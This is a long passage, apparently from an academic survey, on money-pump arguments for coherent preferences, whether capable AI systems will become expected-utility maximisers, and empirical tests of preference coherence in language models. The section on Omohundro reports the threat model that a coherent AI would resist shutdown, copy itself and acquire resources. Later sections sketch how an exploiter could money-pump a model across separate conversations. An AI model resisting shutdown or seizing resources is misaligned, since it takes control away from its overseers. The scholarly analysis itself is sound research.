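
Gustafsson's 2013 argument involves no trades. Like the first objection of Davidson and colleagues, it has Mr. S. choose once among all three contracts. Levy rejects the lesson he draws from this single-choice pump, that vulnerability to exploitation is "indicative, not constitutive" of the fault. The fault is the one charged against the castaway, that her preferences can't settle a choice among all three options, and Levy would not find her at fault.

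Levy's reason is that someone's preferences between pairs need not determine what they prefer when all three options are available. Gustafsson answered a similar objection by stipulating that Mr. S. must choose something. Levy replies that being forced to choose a contract doesn't make Mr. S. prefer another one. That conclusion follows only if his preferences between pairs still apply, which is the point in dispute. The man who would go mountaineering rather than stay at home as a coward may be happy to choose Rome when all three options are available. Mr. S. could also pick a contract at random, or have a separate procedure for choosing among three.

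Levy traces the single-choice pump to an assumption called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which says that someone who has once chosen one option over another must never choose the second when the first is available. He thinks ordinary people break this rule for sensible reasons, so it can't be part of what preference means. In his view, neither version of the money pump shows that cyclic preferences are defective.

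Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects to the single-choice pump. Piper agrees with Gustafsson that Mr. S. would be irrational even if nobody took his money, but argues that a single choice can't display a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once from three contracts, the one he takes is the one he most prefers, and nothing shows that he prefers another. This assumes that choices determine preferences. If preferences are mental rankings, as Gustafsson has since proposed, Mr. S. can have all three preferences in the cycle before he chooses anything.

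Piper also tries to show that the cycle is inconsistent. If Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, then by transitivity he prefers A to C, but he also prefers C to A. This derivation assumes transitivity, which Mr. S. violates. The three preferences don't contradict each other by themselves. They would if each were a belief that one contract is worth more than another on a single scale, because A would then have to be worth more than itself. Lewis's diagnosis would apply to someone with those beliefs, but not to the person who compares flats only in pairs, because that person never gives a flat a value of its own.

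This person is also a problem for the idea that exploitability is a sign of being unable to choose. Their cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense, so they can choose among all three flats, yet a money pump still works on them. Rabinowicz also discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that such cycles can arise because learning that only two options are available may change what someone expects from those options. For example, a candidate who hears that a department is offering only its highest and lowest posts might draw conclusions about how it treats its staff. He could then have cyclic preferences between pairs and still have an ordinary ranking whenever he knows exactly what is on offer.

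Perhaps all cycles share the fault that Ramsey complained about. Suppose the dean lets the candidate choose between two of the contracts, and then between the one he picks and the third.

| First choice | Result without foresight | Result with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | C | B |
| B or C | A | C |
| C or A | B | A |

The same three contracts are available each time, but the order of the offers decides which one he gets. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, and it can happen without his paying anybody. This is a real defect for a candidate who cares which contract he gets. It doesn't matter to the person choosing a flat, since any of the three will do. But it does matter to them if they pay for a flat they could have kept for free, because they would never choose a flat with a fee over the same flat without one. In this case, the loss doesn't seem to be a symptom of a deeper fault,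 and it is the clearest fault that anyone has found in the preferences.

### Is there a fault behind a gap?

These diagnoses fit the person with the apple and the orange even less well. This person doesn't put two values on either fruit, and can choose one of the available options without preferring another. They have not compared the two fruits, which is at most a fault of omission.

In a parallel case about beliefs, Hájek describes people whose confidence covers a range, so that they buy a bet only below the bottom of the range and sell only above the top. Suppose Joachim were like this. He would pay at most £20 for the bet on "A and B" and sell it for no less than £60, and he would pay at most £30 for the bet on A and sell it for no less than £70. The bookmaker's original trick required Joachim to pay more for the first bet than he charged for the second, which is impossible if he pays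 at most £20 and charges at least £70. In 1961 Cedric Smith showed that people with such ranges can avoid sure losses while still violating probability theory. Someone who would never pay anything for a £1 bet, and never sell one for less than £1, is safe from every Dutch book but useless at judging bets, so immunity from exploitation is not much of a sign of good judgement either.

The parallel is limited because a person with a range refuses every bet between their two prices, while a person with a preferential gap may trade and so may end up with A−.

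Such a loss reveals a lack of guidance, because a person with a preference gap needs memory or a rule to avoid it. But a gap is a lack of guidance between two options, so anyone who thought the gap harmless before will still think so. The shopper who prefers a coin toss between two trades, without preferring either trade, provides better evidence of a conflict, because her preferences violate a principle that many people find attractive, though we can discover that without a money pump. Unless the loss reveals some further fault, the penny that the person pays in the Precaution Money Pump is a sign only that they followed the precaution rule.

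## Whether the threat of exploitation will make capable AI systems coherent

Gustafsson uses money pumps to judge preferences, but some AI researchers have used them to predict behaviour. They argue that incoherent agents lose things they value, so AI systems capable enough to avoid such losses will be coherent. This argument doesn't depend on whether the candidate is irrational, but it works only if something would make his preferences coherent.

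### The argument in three premises

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), where he argued that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) concluded that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot with such an architecture will resist being turned off and will try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, developed the argument in essays from 2015 and 2019.

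In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales restated it as three premises.

1. Exploitability: for each axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

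If the first two premises are true, advanced AI systems will satisfy all four axioms and so act as if they maximised expected utility, even if they don't calculate any utilities. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose because he wants to predict what a system will do, whatever goes on inside it. He concludes that all three premises are false as stated, but that weaker versions may be worth defending.

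### Does every violation lead to a loss?

The first premise fails for continuity, since even Gustafsson has only an "almost" money pump for that axiom, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to remove a tiny risk. Bales doubts that an advanced system would always avoid such payments. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. The system wouldn't therefore be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether spending the £100 on something else would be a better way to pursue infinite value.

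One could drop continuity from the argument, because theorists have formal models of agents that violate it, including some agents with preferential gaps. But a model with fewer axioms rules out less behaviour. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation supports it.

Thornley's objection is about completeness. In 2023 he argued that AI safety researchers had spent about fifteen years citing "coherence theorems" that do not exist. A coherence theorem would have to state that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He went through the theorems that people usually cite.

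| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | It does not mention losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Degrees of belief that violate probability theory permit a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor losses |
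| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Gustafsson's money pumps link the axioms to losses, but their premises can be disputed. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they are in doubt too if agents with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation by following the rule he proposes. The Upfront Money Pump still works against cycles of strict preference, because an agent with such a cycle has a preference at every offer.

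A commenter offered Thornley a small theorem of the kind he said was missing. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no series of switches that returns it to where it started costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter had acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every switch.

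Another commenter objected that hardly anyone had made the strong claim Thornley was attacking. The commenter said it is trivially easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except on one tiny matter that will never come up. No utility function would fit all its preferences, but it would be just as dangerous. Thornley answered that whether the relevant situations arise was a separate question from the one he had raised. The commenter's point limits what either side can conclude. Incoherence can survive in a powerful system if it never affects what the system does, but such incoherence gives us no reason to expect the system to behave differently from a coherent one.

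### Why a forecast cannot use "no rational luck"

If every violation of the axioms were exploitable, Gustafsson could call the second candidate irrational even though he never meets a crooked dean, on the ground that luck can't determine whether someone is rational. That judgment gives us no reason to expect the candidate's preferences to change. He earns as much as a colleague with coherent preferences, so an employer who promotes people for their results will treat the two alike.

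The same is true of AI systems. A training algorithm adjusts a system based on its performance, developers keep the versions that do well, and customers pay for the products that work. All three respond to losses that occur or that somebody expects. The probability of meeting an exploiter is therefore decisive for the forecast, although it was irrelevant to Gustafsson's verdict.

For example, suppose a system earns an average reward of 1 per training episode, and a preference cycle reduces its reward by 0.01 in one episode out of every million. The cycle lowers its average reward by 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or one part in a hundred million. If rewards also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1, developers who compared average rewards would need about a hundred trillion episodes to shrink the random error in the average to the size of the cycle's effect.

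A training algorithm might do better than those developers, because it can adjust the system in the episode where the loss occurs. But a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such episode. If the same loss occurred in one episode out of ten, it would lower the average by 0.1 per cent, and both the algorithm and the developers would have a much stronger signal to act on.

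How much an exploiter can take also depends on how incoherent the system is. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a limit for systems whose present forecast differs from the average forecast they expect to make after updating. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that these two forecasts give to any event. If the system's liability is limited, a bookmaker can be sure of taking at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the system's initial wealth. A system that now gives rain a 60 per cent chance, but expects its later forecasts to average 50 per cent, could lose about 9 per cent of its wealth. If its present forecast were 51 per cent instead, it could lose about 1 per cent. So even where exploiters are common, the pressure to remove this kind of inconsistency will probably weaken as the inconsistency shrinks.

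Losses may be more common after training than during it. A company can run the same model in millions of conversations at once, so anyone who discovers a money pump that works on it can use the pump repeatedly and tell other people. Bales notes that an exploiter with access to a system's source code might find its weaknesses more easily. Even without an exploiter, a software agent with cyclic preferences among three file formats might keep converting the same files and pay for the computing time on each round. Its owner would soon notice the bill, but a cycle among options the agent rarely faces might never cost enough for anyone to look for it.

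### What coherence would cost

The case for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent. They will improve systems directly, keep the most capable ones, and use AI to make better AI. If exploitability interferes with competence, this effort should make systems less exploitable. Bales agrees that it probably will, but he doubts that it will eliminate exploitability.

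He points out that some successful institutions are exploitable. Companies are under strong competitive pressure to decide well, yet many boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences like the committed democrat's. Democracies also compete with other states, yet a new government may reverse the last one's preferences. Presumably the resulting losses are small, or the benefits of deciding this way outweigh them. This is only suggestive evidence about AI, because developers can alter a model far more easily than citizens can change a constitution.

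It is also unclear whether more intelligent agents are more coherent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich observed that humans violate the axioms, while many other animals at least approximately satisfy them. An agent that notices more differences between its options can have preferences about all of them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales doesn't consider this decisive, but it counts against assuming that intelligence and coherence always increase together.

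Being immune to money pumps may also be less valuable than it sounds. Like the dean, an exploiter must be able to supply the options, so he can't profit from a cycle that involves a rare mineral unless he has access to it. Someone determined to take the system's money could instead lie to it, threaten it, or use a better understanding of the stock market, all of which work even on agents with perfectly coherent preferences.

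Coherence has disadvantages too. Developers who spend time removing preference cycles can't spend it on making the system better at finance, which might protect more of its money. Coherence also requires a great deal of computation if a system describes the world in detail. With 300 independent yes-or-no facts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible situations, far too many to consider one by one. Even a system that only acts as if it maximised expected utility across all of them needs a way to arrive at the right choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, offers coherence theorems as one answer to why agents would maximise expected utility, but treats the assumption of unbounded computing power as a serious drawback. Bales thinks the difficulty rules out exact maximisation in detailed models of the world, but not approximations or the use of simpler models.

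He describes another drawback of coherence, which applies when AI systems design their successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and wants its successor to be coherent. The successor can't have all three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. But if the successor kept all three preferences, it would be exploitable. Which of these would be more wasteful to the original system again depends on how often each would happen.

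Bales thinks the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, although he doesn't try to measure either. His argument is strongest against the claim that AI systems will satisfy the axioms in every possible situation. He accepts that AI systems may come close to this in situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Because these systems will operate among humans, they might avoid exploitation that humans can carry out and so look coherent in most of their dealings with us. They could still have many preference cycles that nobody has the knowledge or means to exploit.

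### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

An agent might also become coherent because it wants to, without anyone exploiting it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with preferential gaps can often do better by committing themselves to more complete preferences. Their example is two people who share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | David | John |
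|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Together they behave like an agent with gaps in its preferences. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

Suppose someone offers to swap their mushroom for anchovy on 100 evenings, and their anchovy for pepperoni on another 100. John vetoes every trade of the first kind, and David every trade of the second. If both gave up these vetoes, they would still have anchovy on 100 evenings, but pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 100. David's total utility would rise from 400 to 500, and John's from 300 to 400.

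The agreement needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. If they started with anchovy on 300 evenings and were offered pepperoni every time, David would lose by giving up his veto. They could instead draw lots at the start, with a one-in-three chance that David gives up his veto for good. The expected number of anchovy evenings would stay the same, and the only expected change would be 100 evenings of pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with similar gaps has the same incentive to fill them.

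The size of this incentive depends on how likely the relevant offers are. If nobody ever offers anchovy for mushroom, John's agreement to accept that trade changes nothing. In a later discussion, Wentworth conceded that an agent would be indifferent between filling a gap and leaving it open if the relevant trade had zero probability. He expects this to matter less in a large world with many opportunities to trade. But if a trade is very unlikely, the expected gain from committing to it is very small, and even a slight drawback to making the commitment could outweigh it.

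Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent following his forward-looking rule could get the pepperoni without filling any gaps in its preferences. He then asked what could prompt an agent to change its preferences. If it knows a prospect is available, it won't choose one it likes less, so it has nothing to correct. If it doesn't know about the better prospect, it won't know it missed anything.

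Another participant thought an agent should always give up mushroom for anchovy if pepperoni might come later, since the result could only be better than mushroom or incomparable with it. Thornley showed that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Applied to the fruit, it requires a person to prefer:

1. the orange to a coin toss between the orange minus a penny and the apple plus a penny;
2. that coin toss to the apple;
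3. the apple to a coin toss between the apple minus a penny and the orange plus a penny;
4. that second coin toss to the orange.

In each comparison, one side of the coin gives a better result and the other gives an incomparable one. The agreement between David and John leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so it doesn't rely on this principle.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) might still fill the gaps in an agent's preferences before it starts trading. Thornley answers that designers could also choose to create agents with incomplete preferences. If so, a system may have gaps even if filling them could bring a gain, because its designers may want the gaps for some other reason.

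### A pressure of unknown strength

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, defends a more cautious version of the forecast. She thinks agents have an incentive to become coherent, but that this doesn't guarantee they will. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, gives conditions an agent would have to meet to correct itself. It must be able to detect the incoherence and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough for it to prioritise the problem, and the possibility of losing must motivate it to become coherent.

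The last of these conditions is less trivial than it looks. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It could buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and end up a dollar poorer. Since neither trade leaves it worse off by its own preferences, it could conclude that losing a dollar doesn't matter. Grace asks why it should instead treat the loss as a reason to change how it values apples.

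The candidate in the dean's office could ask the same question. He dislikes losing $60, but he paid it in three exchanges, each of which he preferred to refusing. Those preferences conflict with his preference for keeping the money, and he can't tell from the conflict alone which of them to give up. Grace observes that people seem to become more coherent over time, but she doubts that we can infer from this how an unfamiliar kind of mind would respond. An AI system might have a built-in tendency to put money ahead of its other preferences, but then the prediction that it will become coherent would depend on that tendency as well as on the money pump.

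The pressure to become coherent may also come from an AI system's owner. In one of Grace's examples, you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system buys you one for $15 because it values red balls differently on Tuesdays. You have a reason to correct the system even if it detects no mistake. But you want it to follow your preferences, so it will become more coherent only if your preferences are more coherent than its own.

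Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. She notes that they haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though an AI system might be easier to reform. According to AI Impacts, the pressures may be so weak that they are often irrelevant.

### What coherence would let us predict

Bales's third premise faces a different problem, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even an agent that pays to go round a cycle of trades maximises one if the same option counts as a different option at a later time, as in the reply by Davidson and colleagues. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made the point with a robot that only twitches. The robot maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

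Grace replies that the argument needs to show only that coherence makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. An agent's preferences matter as well as its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving in the same way, but the second is more likely to drive off once they settle their disagreement. Similarly, a twitching robot with conflicting preferences might stop twitching if it resolved the conflict, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fitted the twitches.

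Grace also guesses that agents will usually keep something close to their original aims as they become more coherent, and pursue those aims with less waste. For example, a system that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. If she is right, coherence would make such systems better at pursuing goals we can already recognise. Money pump arguments do not establish this hypothesis about how systems change.

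Bales concludes that to make a useful prediction, we have to know something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. *Math for AI safety* suggests that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from how developers train it would be an important advance. Omohundro's chess-playing robot shows why the goal matters. If its utility function gives it a point for every game it wins, anywhere and at any time, it has a reason to stay switched on and acquire more computers. If its utility function counts only a win in the present game, it has no such reason once the game is over, although its preferences can be just as coherent.

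## How coherent the choices of language models are

We can use a utility function to predict what an AI system will do only if the system's choices at least roughly fit one. Researchers have tested this on language models, mostly by asking them to choose repeatedly between two options and checking whether their answers are consistent. Two studies from June 2026 seem to disagree. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single utility ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit it, and that the models passed checks for transitivity. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved one option in small steps and found that models often became less likely to choose it. Both results can be right, because a ranking can predict most choices and still fail on the close ones.

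### Fitting a utility function

Both studies build on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. In each prompt, the researchers described two events, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

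They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 per cent when the two means are equal. If the fitted means predict choices on new pairs, the answers are close to a single ranking.

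The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also picked sets of three options at random and computed the probability that a model's choices among them formed a cycle. This probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Their proxy for completeness, the average confidence with which a model favoured one option, rose with model size. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

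GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the most capable models in that study, are now several generations old. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. Accuracy ranged from 89 to 100 per cent across the 28 combinations of model and subject.

These are good fits, but an exploiter needs only one cycle. A set of 500 options contains about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1 per cent would mean about 207,000 cycles. An exploiter could use only the cycles that would still be there if someone asked the model again.

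### Cycles that come from random answers

Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but answers each question correctly only with probability p and independently of the others. Its answers form a loop if it gets the first two comparisons right and the comparison of A with C wrong, or the first two wrong and the last one right. The probability of this is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

A model whose preferences are never cyclic can still seem to have a cycle if it sometimes answers wrongly. If it answers at random (p = ½), it will seem to have one a quarter of the time. The rate falls to 9 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and to about 1 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy.

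*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 when these models judge such answers. By the formula above, a judge with a fixed ranking could produce even the highest rate by making random mistakes in at most 19 per cent of its comparisons. The rates matter to anyone who relies on such a judge, but they are weak evidence that it has a cycle that someone could reliably exploit.

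One remedy is to include the mistakes in the statistical model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one in which a language model usually picks the better option, more reliably when the difference is bigger, but sometimes answers at random. Asking each question many times also helps, because random mistakes tend to cancel out while a stable cycle will remain.

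However, a cycle can persist when the questions are repeated, even if the model never has cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may draw on several competing rankings, each transitive, and that pooling its answers produces cycles the way majority voting does. If so, the model is like a person whose ranking varies with their mood. Pooling can also hide this variation, because a model whose average choices look stable may use quite different rankings in different conversations.

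### Gaps that forced choice hides

Forced choice also makes completeness harder to measure. Suppose a model prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but has a preferential gap between a car and either sum. It must answer "A" or "B", so it effectively picks at random whenever the car is an option. The four possible pairs of answers to the two questions involving the car are therefore equally likely.

| Car or $3,000? | Car or $3,100? | What the answers look like |
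|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | A ranking with the car first |
| $3,000 | $3,100 | A ranking with the car last |
| Car | $3,100 | A ranking with the car in the middle |
| $3,000 | Car | A cycle |

An observer would never see the gap in the model's preferences. Three times out of four, they would conclude that the preferences are complete and transitive, and otherwise that they contain a cycle.

Repeating the questions would show that the language model chooses the car about half the time, but the Thurstonian model can fit this too. If $3,000, the car and $3,100 have mean utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each sum of money and 10 for the car, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the car over $3,000 about 52 per cent of the time and over $3,100 about 48 per cent of the time, and will practically always choose $3,100 over $3,000. A language model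 with the gap behaves almost exactly like this, so a good fit is no evidence that a language model's preferences are complete.

Mazeika and colleagues discuss a real case like this. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. They conclude that the model expresses indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A". As further evidence, they show that averaging over the two orders makes utility functions fit many models' choices much better.

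This is good evidence that the model had no preference between the car and $3,000. It doesn't show indifference, since a model with a gap would also switch if the money more than tripled. At $3,100 the two would differ, because an indifferent model would take the money whichever option came first, while a model with a gap might still answer "A".

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models decline to choose by answering that their preference was equal or that it depends. When asked directly what they preferred, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers had to leave those answers out to build rankings. So forced choice produces preferences that many models would not otherwise state. But "it depends" may only mean that the question left out something important, and someone who needs more information to choose doesn't necessarily have a gap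 in their preferences.

### Small improvements

Ajayi and colleagues devised a test that resembles the small-improvement arguments for gaps. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, giving seven versions ranked from least to most worth choosing. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a better version to a worse one, it should choose the better version at least as often against the same alternative. They counted how often the rate at which a model chose the statement never fell from one version to the next better one.

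On average, it never fell in 59.5 per cent of cases. The table gives this percentage for the six models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

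The models usually agreed with the researchers about which version of a statement was better, putting two versions in the intended order 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. Some models must therefore have preferred an improved version to the original, and the original to a rival statement, but chosen the rival over the improved version. These preferences form a cycle if each answer reflects a stable preference.

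The test is strict because one extra loss in 20 trials is enough to fail a whole ladder. Most curves still rose overall, and a version's place on the ladder usually helped predict held-out choices. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that gave the same answer to every version would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curves are notably flat, so part of its success may come from not responding to the improvements.

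Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence increases with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. They acknowledge that this is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less so. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models also complied better with the axioms of expected utility theory when they reasoned for longer. That study also found widespread violations.

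Models failed more often on some subjects than on others. With reasoning on, they passed 89 per cent of the time on statements about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. That would fit the hypothesis that a model has several competing rankings, since one trained on the writings of believers and atheists may have learned how both would choose.

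### Wording

To check whether their results depended on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout, so the overall ranking is fairly stable. But the correlation across hundreds of options can be high even if many closely ranked pairs switch order, and a cycle among close options is enough for a money pump.

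Critics have a more basic complaint about the question itself. Someone asked which of two states of the world they prefer may find the question absurd and pick one anyway, and their answer may have little to do with what they would choose if it made a difference. A model might also take the question to be about which piece of news is more welcome. Strangers recover from illness every day, so one recovery is hardly news, but an unexpected gift of $30 is. A model that picked the $30 for this reason would not be valuing a life at less than $30. Mazeika and colleagues tried rewording the question, but that would not rule out this reading if the model interpreted every version the same way.

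A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a study that used the same method, grants that models probably have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but expects the strength of these preferences, and probably their direction, to change with the framing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids the noise of repeated questions by reading the scores a model assigns to each possible answer, and still finds that preferences between economic options vary with how the researchers present the options.

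Coherence also depends on the task. Andrews, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods more consistently than people do in comparable experiments, although each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models the harder task of judging how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. They found large and persistent inconsistencies in all six, too large for one utility function to summarise the answers faithfully. These judgements concerned the person's preferences, not the model's own, but a software agent that relied on them to shop could still lose that person's money.

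### Guaranteed profits from inconsistent forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns. They measured incoherence by the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make it about ten times worse.

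In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews sets out a measure of this kind. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake, which is positive when the bettor buys the bet and negative when the bettor sells it. The bettor's profit is the sum of

bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)

over all the events, where 1ᵢ equals 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1, and tries to make the profit in the worst case as large as possible. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

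Joachim, for example, was 60 per cent confident that Sarah was an astrophysicist and an activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she was an astrophysicist. The bettor's best plan is to stake half on each claim, buying the bet that Sarah is an astrophysicist and selling the bet that she is both. This guarantees a profit of 15p for every £1 staked.

The limit on the stakes is essential. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that anyone who can guarantee a profit of a penny can turn it into a million pounds by multiplying the stakes, so it treats a Dutch book only as a yes-or-no test. The 15p measures how far apart Joachim's two probabilities are, but his loss would also depend on how much he is willing to bet.

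*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) limits the loss differently. It treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automatic market maker, whose prices move as people trade, and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee. With a $1 subsidy for the market maker, a forecaster fails a check if this profit is at least one cent. Someone who gave rain and no rain a 55 per cent chance each would just fail. The measure is stricter for probabilities close to 0 or 1. Andrews reports that this study found substantial violations even in models that used extended reasoning, and that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

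These profits are hypothetical, because nobody offered the models the bets. Even if offered one, a model that states a probability of 60 per cent might turn down a bet priced at that probability.

### From answers to trades

The closest thing to a money-pump experiment on language models seems to be a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to Andrews, they observed that money pumps can exploit models' intransitive preferences, but he doesn't say whether any model made the trades. Apart from this paper, there seems to be no published study in which researchers offered a language model a chain of swaps and recorded whether it ended up paying for what it had at the start. So it is unknown whether inconsistent answers lead to losses of this kind.

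The philosophy paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, and so is open to Dutch books and money pumps. If the argument is sound, no experiment is needed to show that every language model is exploitable in principle, but we would learn little from it about how much models stand to lose.

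The existing tests present each question separately, usually without the model's earlier answers, so they measure something close to what drmaciver called static preferences. The results are useful evidence of how a model tends to choose between two options in isolation, at least if its answers are stable when researchers repeat the question and swap the order of the options. In a real series of trades within one conversation, the model would have the earlier offers in its context. It might use them to detect the pump and refuse the last swap, as the wary trader did, or to follow a rule like Thornley's, which depends on what it has already turned down.

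An exploiter could try to get around this by opening a new conversation for each swap. Suppose a model manages an account and keeps no record of past trades. If it uses one ranking in the first conversation and another in the second, the exploiter could charge for every swap until the account again held what it started with, even if neither ranking contained a cycle.

A money pump also requires the model to pay for what it says it prefers. *Do LLMs have desires* describes a way to test whether stated preferences affect what models do. The experimenters looked for tasks on which models did better when told to try as hard as they could. The instruction made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but it did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. If a model's preferences motivated it, promising it an outcome that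 it ranked highly should improve this work too.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also compares fitted utilities with behaviour, and reports a gap between them even though the utilities predicted the models' choices well. A model that won't write a better essay for an outcome it ranks highly may not pay a dollar for it either. In that case, an exploiter would earn nothing from a cycle in the model's answers.

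## Training AI agents toward coherence or deliberately short of it

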